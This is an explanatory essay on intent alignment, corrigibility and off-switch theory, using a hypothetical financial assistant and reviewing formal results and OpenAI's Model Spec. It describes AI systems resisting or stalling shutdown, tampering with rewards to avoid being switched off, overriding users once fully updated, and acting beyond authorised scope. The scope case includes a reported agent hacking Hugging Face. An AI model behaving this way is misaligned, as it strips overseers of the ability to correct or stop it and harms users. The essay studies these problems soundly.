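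One of Demski's requirements is that people can give uncertain feedback. When Ruth says that she would "probably" rather keep the flat, her answer should count for less than a firm yes. He prefers to let people indicate how strong the evidence is rather than what probability the AI should end up with. If her "probably" counts as four-to-one evidence that she wants to keep the flat, an assistant that had put the probability at 50% moves to 80%, while one that had good reason to put it at only 20% moves to 50%.

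Feedback should also be *reinterpretable*. Suppose that for five years Ruth has answered the monthly letter with "fine", and the assistant then learns that she says this when she hasn't read it. It should discount those five years of approval. An AI can't do that if it turns each reply into a permanent adjustment as soon as it arrives. Demski says his first attempt at a formal design had this flaw. His *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* says that people's systematic biases make reinterpretation necessary.

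Finally, the assistant should be able to learn at every level. It can be wrong about fund fees, about what Ruth values, or about how to find out what she values, and her feedback should be able to correct any of these mistakes. Since people can comment on only a few levels, what the assistant learns at one level has to carry over to the others. Ruth should also be able to criticize its reasoning when she can't point to a bad result, for example by telling it not to draw conclusions from anything she writes after midnight. Every part of the system that handles such criticism should also be open to it.

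It isn't clear how to build this. A hypothesis may include claims about how to judge hypotheses, so how much the AI trusts it can depend on the hypothesis itself. One reader thought a couple of people working part-time could probably solve this in a few years. Demski agreed that it doesn't have to take long on its own, but said part of the difficulty is meeting all the requirements at once.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, thought that having an AI learn to map what people say to what they really mean restated the problem, because the feedback that teaches the mapping might be wrong too. He also saw no guarantee that different systems examining themselves would reach the same conclusions. He pointed out that the original agenda hadn't argued that its requirements were critical to safety, though Demski's later piece did more to motivate them.

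An assistant with good intentions would do a fair amount of this. A new secretary who wants to know what her boss thinks soon learns not to rely on his "fine" on a Friday. An assistant with the same motive and some skill would weigh Ruth's hesitations and reread her old letters.

The requirement about levels is harder to derive. Suppose training has given the assistant a fixed habit of treating complaints as venting. When Ruth complains that it never listens to complaints, it will treat that as venting too. It is disposed to correct its mistakes, but the habit makes it misread the evidence of this one. Christiano hopes that a nearly corrigible agent will improve itself, but that depends on the agent recognizing the user's corrections, which this assistant fails to do. Someone has to build the assistant so that Ruth can change the habit.

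### When a question is worth asking

Christiano's considerations about when to ask can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the assistant's confidence that it has understood Ruth, *L* the harm if it hasn't, and *c* the cost of bothering her. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

The assistant is 90% sure that the user said "never sell at a loss" only to prevent panic selling. If it is wrong, selling the shares will upset her as much as losing $2,000 would. The expected harm of selling without asking is 0.1 × $2,000 = $200, so the assistant should ask, even if the interruption is as unwelcome as a $20 charge. If it is 98% sure which account she uses for the gas bill, and a mistake would cost $30, the expected harm is 60 cents and it should pay without asking.

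Asking is less valuable when the user's answers are unreliable. Suppose there are two possible readings, mistaking either for the other is equally bad, and Ruth's answer is right 73% of the time. If the assistant is 90% sure of its reading and she contradicts it, its confidence falls to about 77%. It will still act on its own reading, so asking was pointless. If it is only 60% sure, it will follow her answer, and its chance of being right rises to 73%. That increase is worth 0.13 × $2,000 = $260.

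So an assistant that thinks Ruth is muddled, or thinks it is perceptive, will rarely consult her. The formula uses the assistant's own estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong even if the assistant sincerely wants to serve her. Suppose it is 99.5% sure of its reading but would actually be wrong 30% of the time. It expects to do $10 worth of harm and doesn't ask her, when the true figure is $600.

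Jo and colleagues give a similar formula for AI systems in general. An assistant should minimize the expected cost of a wrong response plus λ times the cost of gathering more context, where λ sets how much the second cost counts. They treat λ as the developer's decision, although they add that it might differ between users. Christiano's definition implies that it belongs to the user, since how much she minds an interruption is part of what she wants. (A developer may have its own reasons to prefer fewer questions, or more.)

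### Before the question

The strongest argument for leaving this to the assistant's good intentions is that a good assistant asks when it is unsure what Ruth wants. When asking isn't worth the trouble, it makes a sensible guess that she would forgive if it were wrong. It therefore needs no separate theory of how to handle missing, noisy or contradictory feedback.

But the assistant can only ask Ruth about a doubt if it has one, and that depends on how it has already interpreted her. Her shares cost $15,000 and are now worth $12,000, but they have also paid her $3,500 in dividends. If "at a loss" takes dividends into account, she is $500 ahead, the sale breaks no rule, and the assistant has nothing to ask. If it refers only to the price, the two rules conflict. So the assistant has to interpret the phrase before it can see the contradiction that Kosoy would have it explain.

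The assistant can avoid some of this problem by asking Ruth about the trade instead of the rule. If it writes, "I plan to sell shares for $12,000 that cost you $15,000, so that you have a full year's expenses in cash," she can recognize the trade and object to it, whatever either of them means by "loss". If the assistant lists such trades in its monthly letter even when it sees no problem, she can also catch misreadings it never suspected. This depends on her reading the letter, which she didn't do for five years.

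### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Language models have had trouble with a much easier task, in which users don't contradict themselves and eventually give all the information needed. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting.

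The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, on three of the six tasks:

| Task | Complete instruction | All the pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
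| Writing Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |

The middle column shows that little was lost by cutting up the instructions. The models could do the tasks and had all the information by the end.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times to separate the models' ability from their reliability. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and stick to them when the details arrived. The two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the request into two pieces was enough to hurt performance.

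On four of the tasks, a last message that restated all the pieces raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, though it scored 93.0 when given the complete instruction at the start. A real assistant can't predict which message will be the last, but Ruth could protect herself by restating everything relevant in one new message before a big decision.

The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these scores don't measure current systems. The users were also simulated. Laban and colleagues think real conversations would go worse, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply the missing details. The experiment does show that a model that can do a task and receives all the information it needs can still fail because it settled on an interpretation of the request too early.

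Training models to ask more questions might help, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Jo and colleagues tried two methods, CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, in realistic writing, education and advice situations. CollabLLM often produced a complete, polished result before the user had made the important decisions. STaR-GATE tended to ask generic and sometimes unnecessary questions, which delayed useful help. These were qualitative trials without success rates, so they show how such training can go wrong but not how often.

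### When she has no answer yet

Both methods assume that the user knows what she wants and has left part of it out. Ruth, who is sixty-two, asks her assistant to plan her retirement. She hasn't decided whether to stay in the city, and hasn't noticed that she needs to. If the assistant asks what income she would like, she will probably name a figure, but it won't reveal much about what she wants. The figure may even do harm, because people tend to stay close to the first number or draft they see. Jo and colleagues call this anchoring and list it among the ways an assistant can fail people whose goals are still forming.

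Another is "false satisfaction", where the user is pleased now and worse off later. They suggest measuring it by how far her satisfaction drops over time. If Ruth rates the retirement plan 9 out of 10 on the day she gets it and 5 a year later, the score is 4. Developers rarely have such data, because collecting it requires going back to users long after the conversation has ended.

Jo and colleagues propose that the assistant work out what stage the user has reached and match its help to that. While Ruth is still deciding what kind of life she wants, it would ask her questions and offer contrasting possibilities. It would draw up a budget only once she had decided. It would also tell her what stage it thought she was at, so that she could correct it. The proposal is an untested research agenda, and they admit that users often prefer quick answers and that too much friction becomes paternalism.

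An assistant trying to do what Ruth wants, in Christiano's idealized sense, would have reason to work like this without special training. In the everyday sense, she wanted a plan, and an assistant that gives her one within a minute has done what she wanted. If the assistant only writes the plan, the difference between the two senses may amount to an afternoon of revisions. But her assistant can also trade, and if it starts selling shares that same afternoon to carry out the plan, she may discover what she wanted only when it is too late to get it.

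## Guarantees added on top of intent

Ruth's assistant may misunderstand her request for a retirement plan and start selling shares before she notices. Its good intentions won't stop it if it has no doubt that it understood her. Its designers could limit how much harm a misunderstanding can do. Researchers have tried to do this with theorems about how an AI behaves, and AI companies with written rules.

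### No worse than the baseline

Kosoy's second condition, the dangerousness bound, is meant for an AI that understands its user too poorly for the regret bound to apply but is still powerful enough to ruin her.

The bound compares the AI with a fairly safe baseline policy. For Ruth, the baseline might be to pay her bills and otherwise leave her savings alone. The comparison works like this:

1. Choose an event S that the AI could observe, such as the arrival of a better assistant.
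2. Calculate the user's expected utility if the baseline runs until S and the best policy, given what she knows, runs afterwards.
3. Calculate her expected utility if the AI runs until S and the best policy runs afterwards.
4. Subtract the AI's total from the baseline's.

Kosoy calls the result the AI's dangerousness with respect to S. If it is zero or negative, running the AI until S leaves the user no worse off than running the baseline. Suppose a better assistant arrives in five years. In thousands of dollars, the totals might be:

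| What runs for the first five years | Value in those years | Value afterwards | Total | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline | 10 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| A cautious assistant | 12 | 50 | 62 | −2 |
| An assistant that locks her savings into a twenty-year contract | 18 | 30 | 48 | 12 |

The contract pays well at first, and its harm shows up only because the calculation uses the best policy after S. If the baseline continued forever instead, it might earn only another 20 in the later years, for a total of 30. An assistant that signed the contract and also earned 20 later would then score higher, at 38, even though it had destroyed an opportunity that a better assistant could have used.

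Kosoy wants dangerousness to stay low for every S in any world where the baseline and most questions are fairly safe and the user's beliefs don't change too fast. The AI has to avoid making things much worse than they would be without it, but it doesn't have to do well in all these worlds.

She thinks this may be possible because an AI can test its predictions of a user's answers without a correct theory of the user. If the assistant draws 300 questions at random from a fixed collection and correctly predicts all of Ruth's answers, it can be about 95% confident that its error rate on that collection is below 1%, whatever it believed about her beforehand. It then takes only actions that it can show to be safe using this tested knowledge, and otherwise follows the baseline. The test covers only questions in the collection, so 300 questions about bills would reveal little about how well the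 assistant predicts Ruth's answers about boats.

Kosoy also applies the measure to a user who tries to shut the AI down. The AI can comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing anything irreversible, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to the user to stop her. Complying is the baseline. Suppose Ruth's stated beliefs support the shutdown, each day of delay does her 1 unit of harm, and locking her out for good would do 40. If the assistant's dangerousness can't exceed 3, it can stall for at most three days and can never lock her out for good. Kosoy claims only that such an AI would resist defensively for a short time and then comply, which is a weaker guarantee than most people expect from an off-switch.

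The bound covers the sincere assistant with absurd beliefs about its user, which the argument from good intentions couldn't do. But an assistant that can't verify its understanding has to stick to the baseline, and the baseline has to be safe. Leaving Ruth's savings alone isn't very safe if her emergency reserve is in a bond fund that she wrongly thinks can't lose money.

Developers already use a rougher baseline. When they train a language model with rewards, they penalize it for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard can fail when the base model is a Bayesian predictor. In unfamiliar situations, the predictor has too little evidence about what a careful person would do to rule out many actions, so the trained model can stay close to it and still do things a careful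 person wouldn't.

Kosoy thinks her own bound looks infeasible if the AI has to debate its own explanations, as it does in her dialogic scheme. The assistant can become certain that Ruth would say yes to a question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change her answer, because nobody can test every rebuttal.

Most guarantees of good performance in reinforcement learning assume that an AI can recover from any error. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) drop that assumption and let the AI ask for help. They prove that in their setting any algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns high reward, meaning that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But the helper must know more than the AI, and Ruth doesn't know more than the AI about bond funds.

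### An AI with a reason to wait

Kosoy considered her bound an improvement on assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed these games with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, and discussed them on AXRP. In an assistance game, a person and an AI both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In a version called the off-switch game, the AI can act, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to let it act.

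Suppose the assistant wants to move Ruth's savings to another bank. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would gain 10 from the move and a 40% chance that she would lose 10, and it believes she knows which. Switching itself off is worth 0. Moving the money at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it waits, she will allow a good move and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

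The assistant waits, even without a rule about off-switches, because it shares the user's goals and she knows something it doesn't. This is the best formal support for the view that deference follows from good intentions.

The result depends on how much the assistant trusts her. Let *p* be its confidence that the move is good, with *p* at least one half, and let *e* be the chance that Ruth makes the wrong decision in either case. Moving the money at once is worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better when

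1 − *p* > *e*.

So the assistant defers only while it thinks it is more likely than Ruth to be wrong. As it gets to know her, 1 − *p* shrinks, and eventually the assistant stops waiting. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference, and raised it as an objection to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley. Once the AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no reason to let them correct it.

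Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates the objection with an imaginary conversation. People believe they have built an AI to satisfy their preferences, but it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. It resists when they try to shut it down. They point out that if it lets them, they will probably fill the universe with things that are the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

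A milder version of this could happen to Ruth. Suppose her assistant can only consider hypotheses in which she wants to leave her nephews as much money as possible, and it is unsure only how she would divide it between them. It will ask her about the division, but when she asks for the boat, it can't treat her request as evidence that she wants one. Once it knows how to divide the money, it has nothing more to ask her and no reason to stop when she tells it to.

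A defender of assistance games can reply that an AI whose hypotheses include the truth wouldn't behave like this. If it had learned everything about what Ruth wants, she would lose nothing when it stopped deferring. Designers can also give it a wide enough range of hypotheses that it never becomes certain of a false one. Changeable users help a little, because an AI that can't predict Ruth's next change of mind always has something left to learn from her.

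That reply is good as long as the designers got the hypotheses right, but people want an off-switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong. Astral Codex Ten Podcast distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, so good that nobody would want to stop it, from a corrigible one that people can stop and fix, and adds that nobody realistically expects to build a sovereign on the first try, or even the thousandth. The reply works for a sovereign, but if an early system has faulty hypotheses, an assistance game protects people no more than the AI's intentions do.

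### Corrigibility as the target

Some researchers, including Max Harms, would therefore make corrigibility a target in its own right instead of expecting it to follow from an AI's wish to help. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* notes that people in the field had been stressing the importance of corrigibility for almost a decade.

Its best-known formal description comes from Soares and colleagues, who listed five requirements in 2015. A corrigible AI:

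- shuts down when someone presses the button
- doesn't stop people from pressing it
- doesn't press it itself or get someone else to
- makes sure that any AI it builds also obeys the button
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

This is much narrower than what Christiano means by corrigibility.

One way to meet such requirements is to change what the AI has preferences about. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) recommend training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Ruth's assistant would prefer a profitable five years to an unprofitable five years, but would have no preference between running for five years and running for twenty. It would therefore have no reason to spend her money or its own effort on delaying a shutdown.

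*Defining corrigible and useful goals* describes another way to do this, by transforming the rewards used in training so that they consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour. Its author doubts that current models try to maximize their rewards, or anything else, but worries that developers will make later models more goal-directed to improve their performance.

### Five scores in strict order

The most ambitious formal results are in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which first shows why an AI with a single reward can't be relied on to be corrigible. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 0 forever once it is shut down, but can also tamper with its reward and fix it at more than twice the most it could otherwise earn at any step. An AI that maximizes reward will then tamper and avoid shutdown. Nayebi proves that no single reward meets all five of the 2015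 requirements in every situation of this kind.

So he gives the AI five separate scores and ranks them:

| Rank | What the score rewards | Example for Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for approval before acting | It asks before it sells shares |
| 2 | Keeping the off-switch working | It never changes her password |
| 3 | Telling the truth | It doesn't hide a loss |
| 4 | Avoiding side effects that close off options | It avoids a twenty-year contract |
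| 5 | Doing the task well | It earns a good return |

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that stop it from trading a high-ranked score for lower ones. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, while side effects have a weight of 30, truthfulness 40, the off-switch 50 and approval 70. Acting without approval drops the approval score from 1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 2 × 70 = 140. Waiting leaves the off-switch working, so acting can't raise that score. Acting could add at most 80 from truthfulness, 30 from side effects and 20 from the task, or 130 in total, so the assistant always waits for approval.

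This answers the problem of fully updated deference. The assistant waits no matter how much it has learned about Ruth or how poor her judgement is, because waiting has a value of its own. Nayebi's approach also avoids a strange result that Garber and colleagues found in off-switch games, where giving the person more information can make the AI less likely to wait.

The drawback is that the assistant must wait for approval of everything it does, including paying the gas bill. An assistant that only tried to do what Ruth wants would skip most of these requests, and she would probably prefer that. She could approve a year's bills in advance, but then the approval requirement would not protect her from mistakes about bills during that year.

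Nor does obedience make the assistant useful. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent. An assistant could propose a terrible investment, wait politely, and make it when Ruth says yes. Another could ignore the off-switch and make her rich. To show that his AI benefits its user on average, or at least does no harm, he needs two further assumptions:

- *Vigilance*: she always stops the AI when the information she has implies that its plan is worse for her than shutting down.
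- *Caution*: shutting the AI down at the start would not, on average, leave her with a negative outcome.

Ruth isn't vigilant, since she answered "fine" for five years to letters she hadn't read. Caution is easier to arrange because the bank could be ready to take over her payments if the assistant stopped. But a guarantee of benefit that requires the user to catch every bad plan is least useful to people who need the most help.

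### How far the proof reaches

Nayebi's scores would have to be learned in training, so they would contain errors. He proves that, for a single action, the chance of a failure (acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step) rises at most in proportion to the errors in the scores and in the AI's planning. But the proof requires the scoring error to be small in every possible situation, including situations unlike anything in training. Nayebi acknowledges that this leaves the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases and generalizing from them. That problem is a large part of what needs solving when an assistant misunderstands Ruth's rarest and most important decisions.

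His result for a series of actions has a more surprising limit. It uses a discount factor γ, like the one in Kosoy's regret bound, and requires certain safety margins to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest total score possible in one step. One of those margins is always smaller than the weight on side effects. The rules for choosing the weights also make *M* more than 4.5 times that weight. All of this can be true only if

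9γ/(1 − γ) < 1,

which means that γ is below 0.1.

If each step is a day, tomorrow then matters to the assistant less than a tenth as much as today, and the day after that less than a hundredth, so it couldn't plan even a weekend. The limit on the chance of failure also gets looser as the number of steps grows. For five steps it includes a factor of more than 11,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the limit to be useful. The theorem as it stands doesn't apply to an assistant that plans years ahead, though a better proof might relax these conditions.

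Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite the AI. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever break the requirements, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, which no computer can do in general. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, so inspectors could keep certifying Ruth's assistant for short periods, but nobody could issue a general certificate for all thirty years.

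### What OpenAI writes down

Companies can't wait for these proofs, so they write rules in the meantime. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, called the assistant a tool for empowering users and developers, and began with the principle of maximizing users' freedom and the help they get. In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the document on five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address.

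According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, a model should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally. This is close to Christiano's definition, except that three parties' intentions count. CNA also compares the approach to that of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which guides its models with a written "constitution" of principles.

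Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes what each value covers, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe several rules from earlier versions. Together they show which of Ruth's difficulties OpenAI treats as part of serving intent and which have rules of their own:

| Difficulty | How OpenAI deals with it | Part of serving intent? |
|---|---|---|
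| Changing preferences | Guidance on using context and memories to understand what people want | Yes |
| Conflicting instructions | A chain of command that ranks instructions | Yes, but with a fixed ranking |
| False beliefs | Guidance on false or unsupported premises | Has its own guidance |
| Manipulation and autonomy | The value of human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Has its own value |
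| Long-term wellbeing | The value of care, and a 2025 rule on real-world ties | Has its own value and rule |
| Limits of authorization | 2025 rules on the scope of autonomy and on side effects | Has its own rules |

OpenAI therefore agrees with Shah about changes of mind. It gives the model advice on interpreting the evidence but no formula for weighing Ruth's views at forty-five against her views at sixty-two.

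The chain of command gives each instruction a level of authority. In September 2025 OpenAI set the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, if a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule instead. If she asks the model to make fun of her, it should generally do so, because her request has more authority than the policy against abuse. This ranking helps when Ruth and the company that built her assistant want different things, but not when her rules about selling at a loss and keeping a year's cash conflict, because both have the same rank.

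The rule on scope is more useful to Ruth. It lets the assistant act only within limits agreed with the user, who has to accept the permitted actions, the smaller goals along the way and the costs. OpenAI compares this to a consultant whose contract lists the work to be done. If Ruth has asked only for a retirement plan, the assistant has no permission to start selling shares. The rule adds to good intentions because it doesn't depend on the assistant guessing correctly what kind of retirement she wants. However, it requires more paperwork, and it leaves a loophole because OpenAI allows the agreement to be implicit. An assistant that has traded for Ruth for seventeen years might think she has already agreed.

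Under the rule on side effects, the model should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and choose reversible ones where it can. OpenAI revised this guidance in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Dai's objection applies here too, because the assistant can't tell whether selling the inherited shares is reversible without knowing what they mean to Ruth.

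The rule on real-world ties goes furthest beyond Ruth's intent. It discourages the assistant from doing anything that might isolate a user or make her emotionally dependent on it, even if she thinks of it as a companion. OpenAI made it a root rule, so Ruth can't switch it off. If she becomes lonely at eighty and asks her assistant to agree that she needs no other friends, the rule works against what she wants at that moment. It may well serve what she would want on reflection, but OpenAI decided that in advance for everyone, and the rule will intrude on some users.

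The October revision also bears on corrigibility. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), says that OpenAI added a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or shut down the model. OpenAI could have left the principle out if it were sure that such cooperation followed from faithfulness to intent. The principle is easy to write and guards against a model that sincerely concludes that Ruth would be better off if nobody could stop the model.

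The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed by the revision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Most of Ruth's cases are difficult.

### Whose intent do the rules serve?

One view is that following such rules is itself intent alignment, because the model should follow the intent of everyone with authority to instruct it, which includes correctly resolving conflicts between them. When a model refuses to help with a bomb, for example, it is doing what OpenAI wants. Supporters also point out that no list of instructions covers every case, so a model has to interpret instructions with some common sense about what people value, which is part of understanding anyone's intent.

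The opposing view is that intent alignment requires someone who can keep correcting the AI. If OpenAI writes a rule before the model starts work and nobody can override it afterwards, the model is following a fixed value rather than anyone's continuing wishes. By this test, a default that Ruth or a developer can change belongs to intent alignment, but the root rule on real-world ties doesn't. OpenAI can still revise the rules for later models, and it announced at least five updates to the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, but a user can't revise them during a conversation.

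The disagreement is partly about who counts as the user. If OpenAI and the developer count, a model that follows the Spec is intent-aligned almost by definition, but Ruth can no longer take the term to mean that the assistant is on her side when her wishes and theirs differ. If only Ruth's intent counts, the rules add something to intent alignment, because some of them apply even when she wishes otherwise. The second usage is more informative for anyone deciding whether to hand over her savings.

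A rule against harm can also protect other people, whose interests the user's intent may leave out. Suppose that Ruth is getting divorced and asks the assistant to hide some of her money from the court. Understanding her wishes better would only help it hide the money more effectively, but a rule against harm would cover this case. Some critics of instruction-following think that trained refusals are too easy to get around, and that a model needs to weigh the consequences for other people itself. Such a model could handle cases that no rule mentions, but it might also overrule Ruth when she has done nothing wrong, based on values that she can't correct.

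### When the model breaks the rule

A written rule protects Ruth only if the model follows it. CNA reports that OpenAI has admitted its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and is looking for new ways to train them on it. In 2025, OpenAI published its rule on the scope of autonomy, but during testing in 2026 one of its agents still hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

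In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI accepted that a model's behaviour can't deal with every risk by itself. Ruth's bank, rather than her assistant, can enforce her limit of withdrawing no more than a tenth of her savings in a day. The limit then holds even if the assistant misreads her, a thief fools it, or its developer trained it badly. It won't stop a foolish investment within her accounts, and it applies equally to a theft and a change of mind. When she decides at sixty-two to spend a third of her savings on a boat, she will need four days to withdraw the money.
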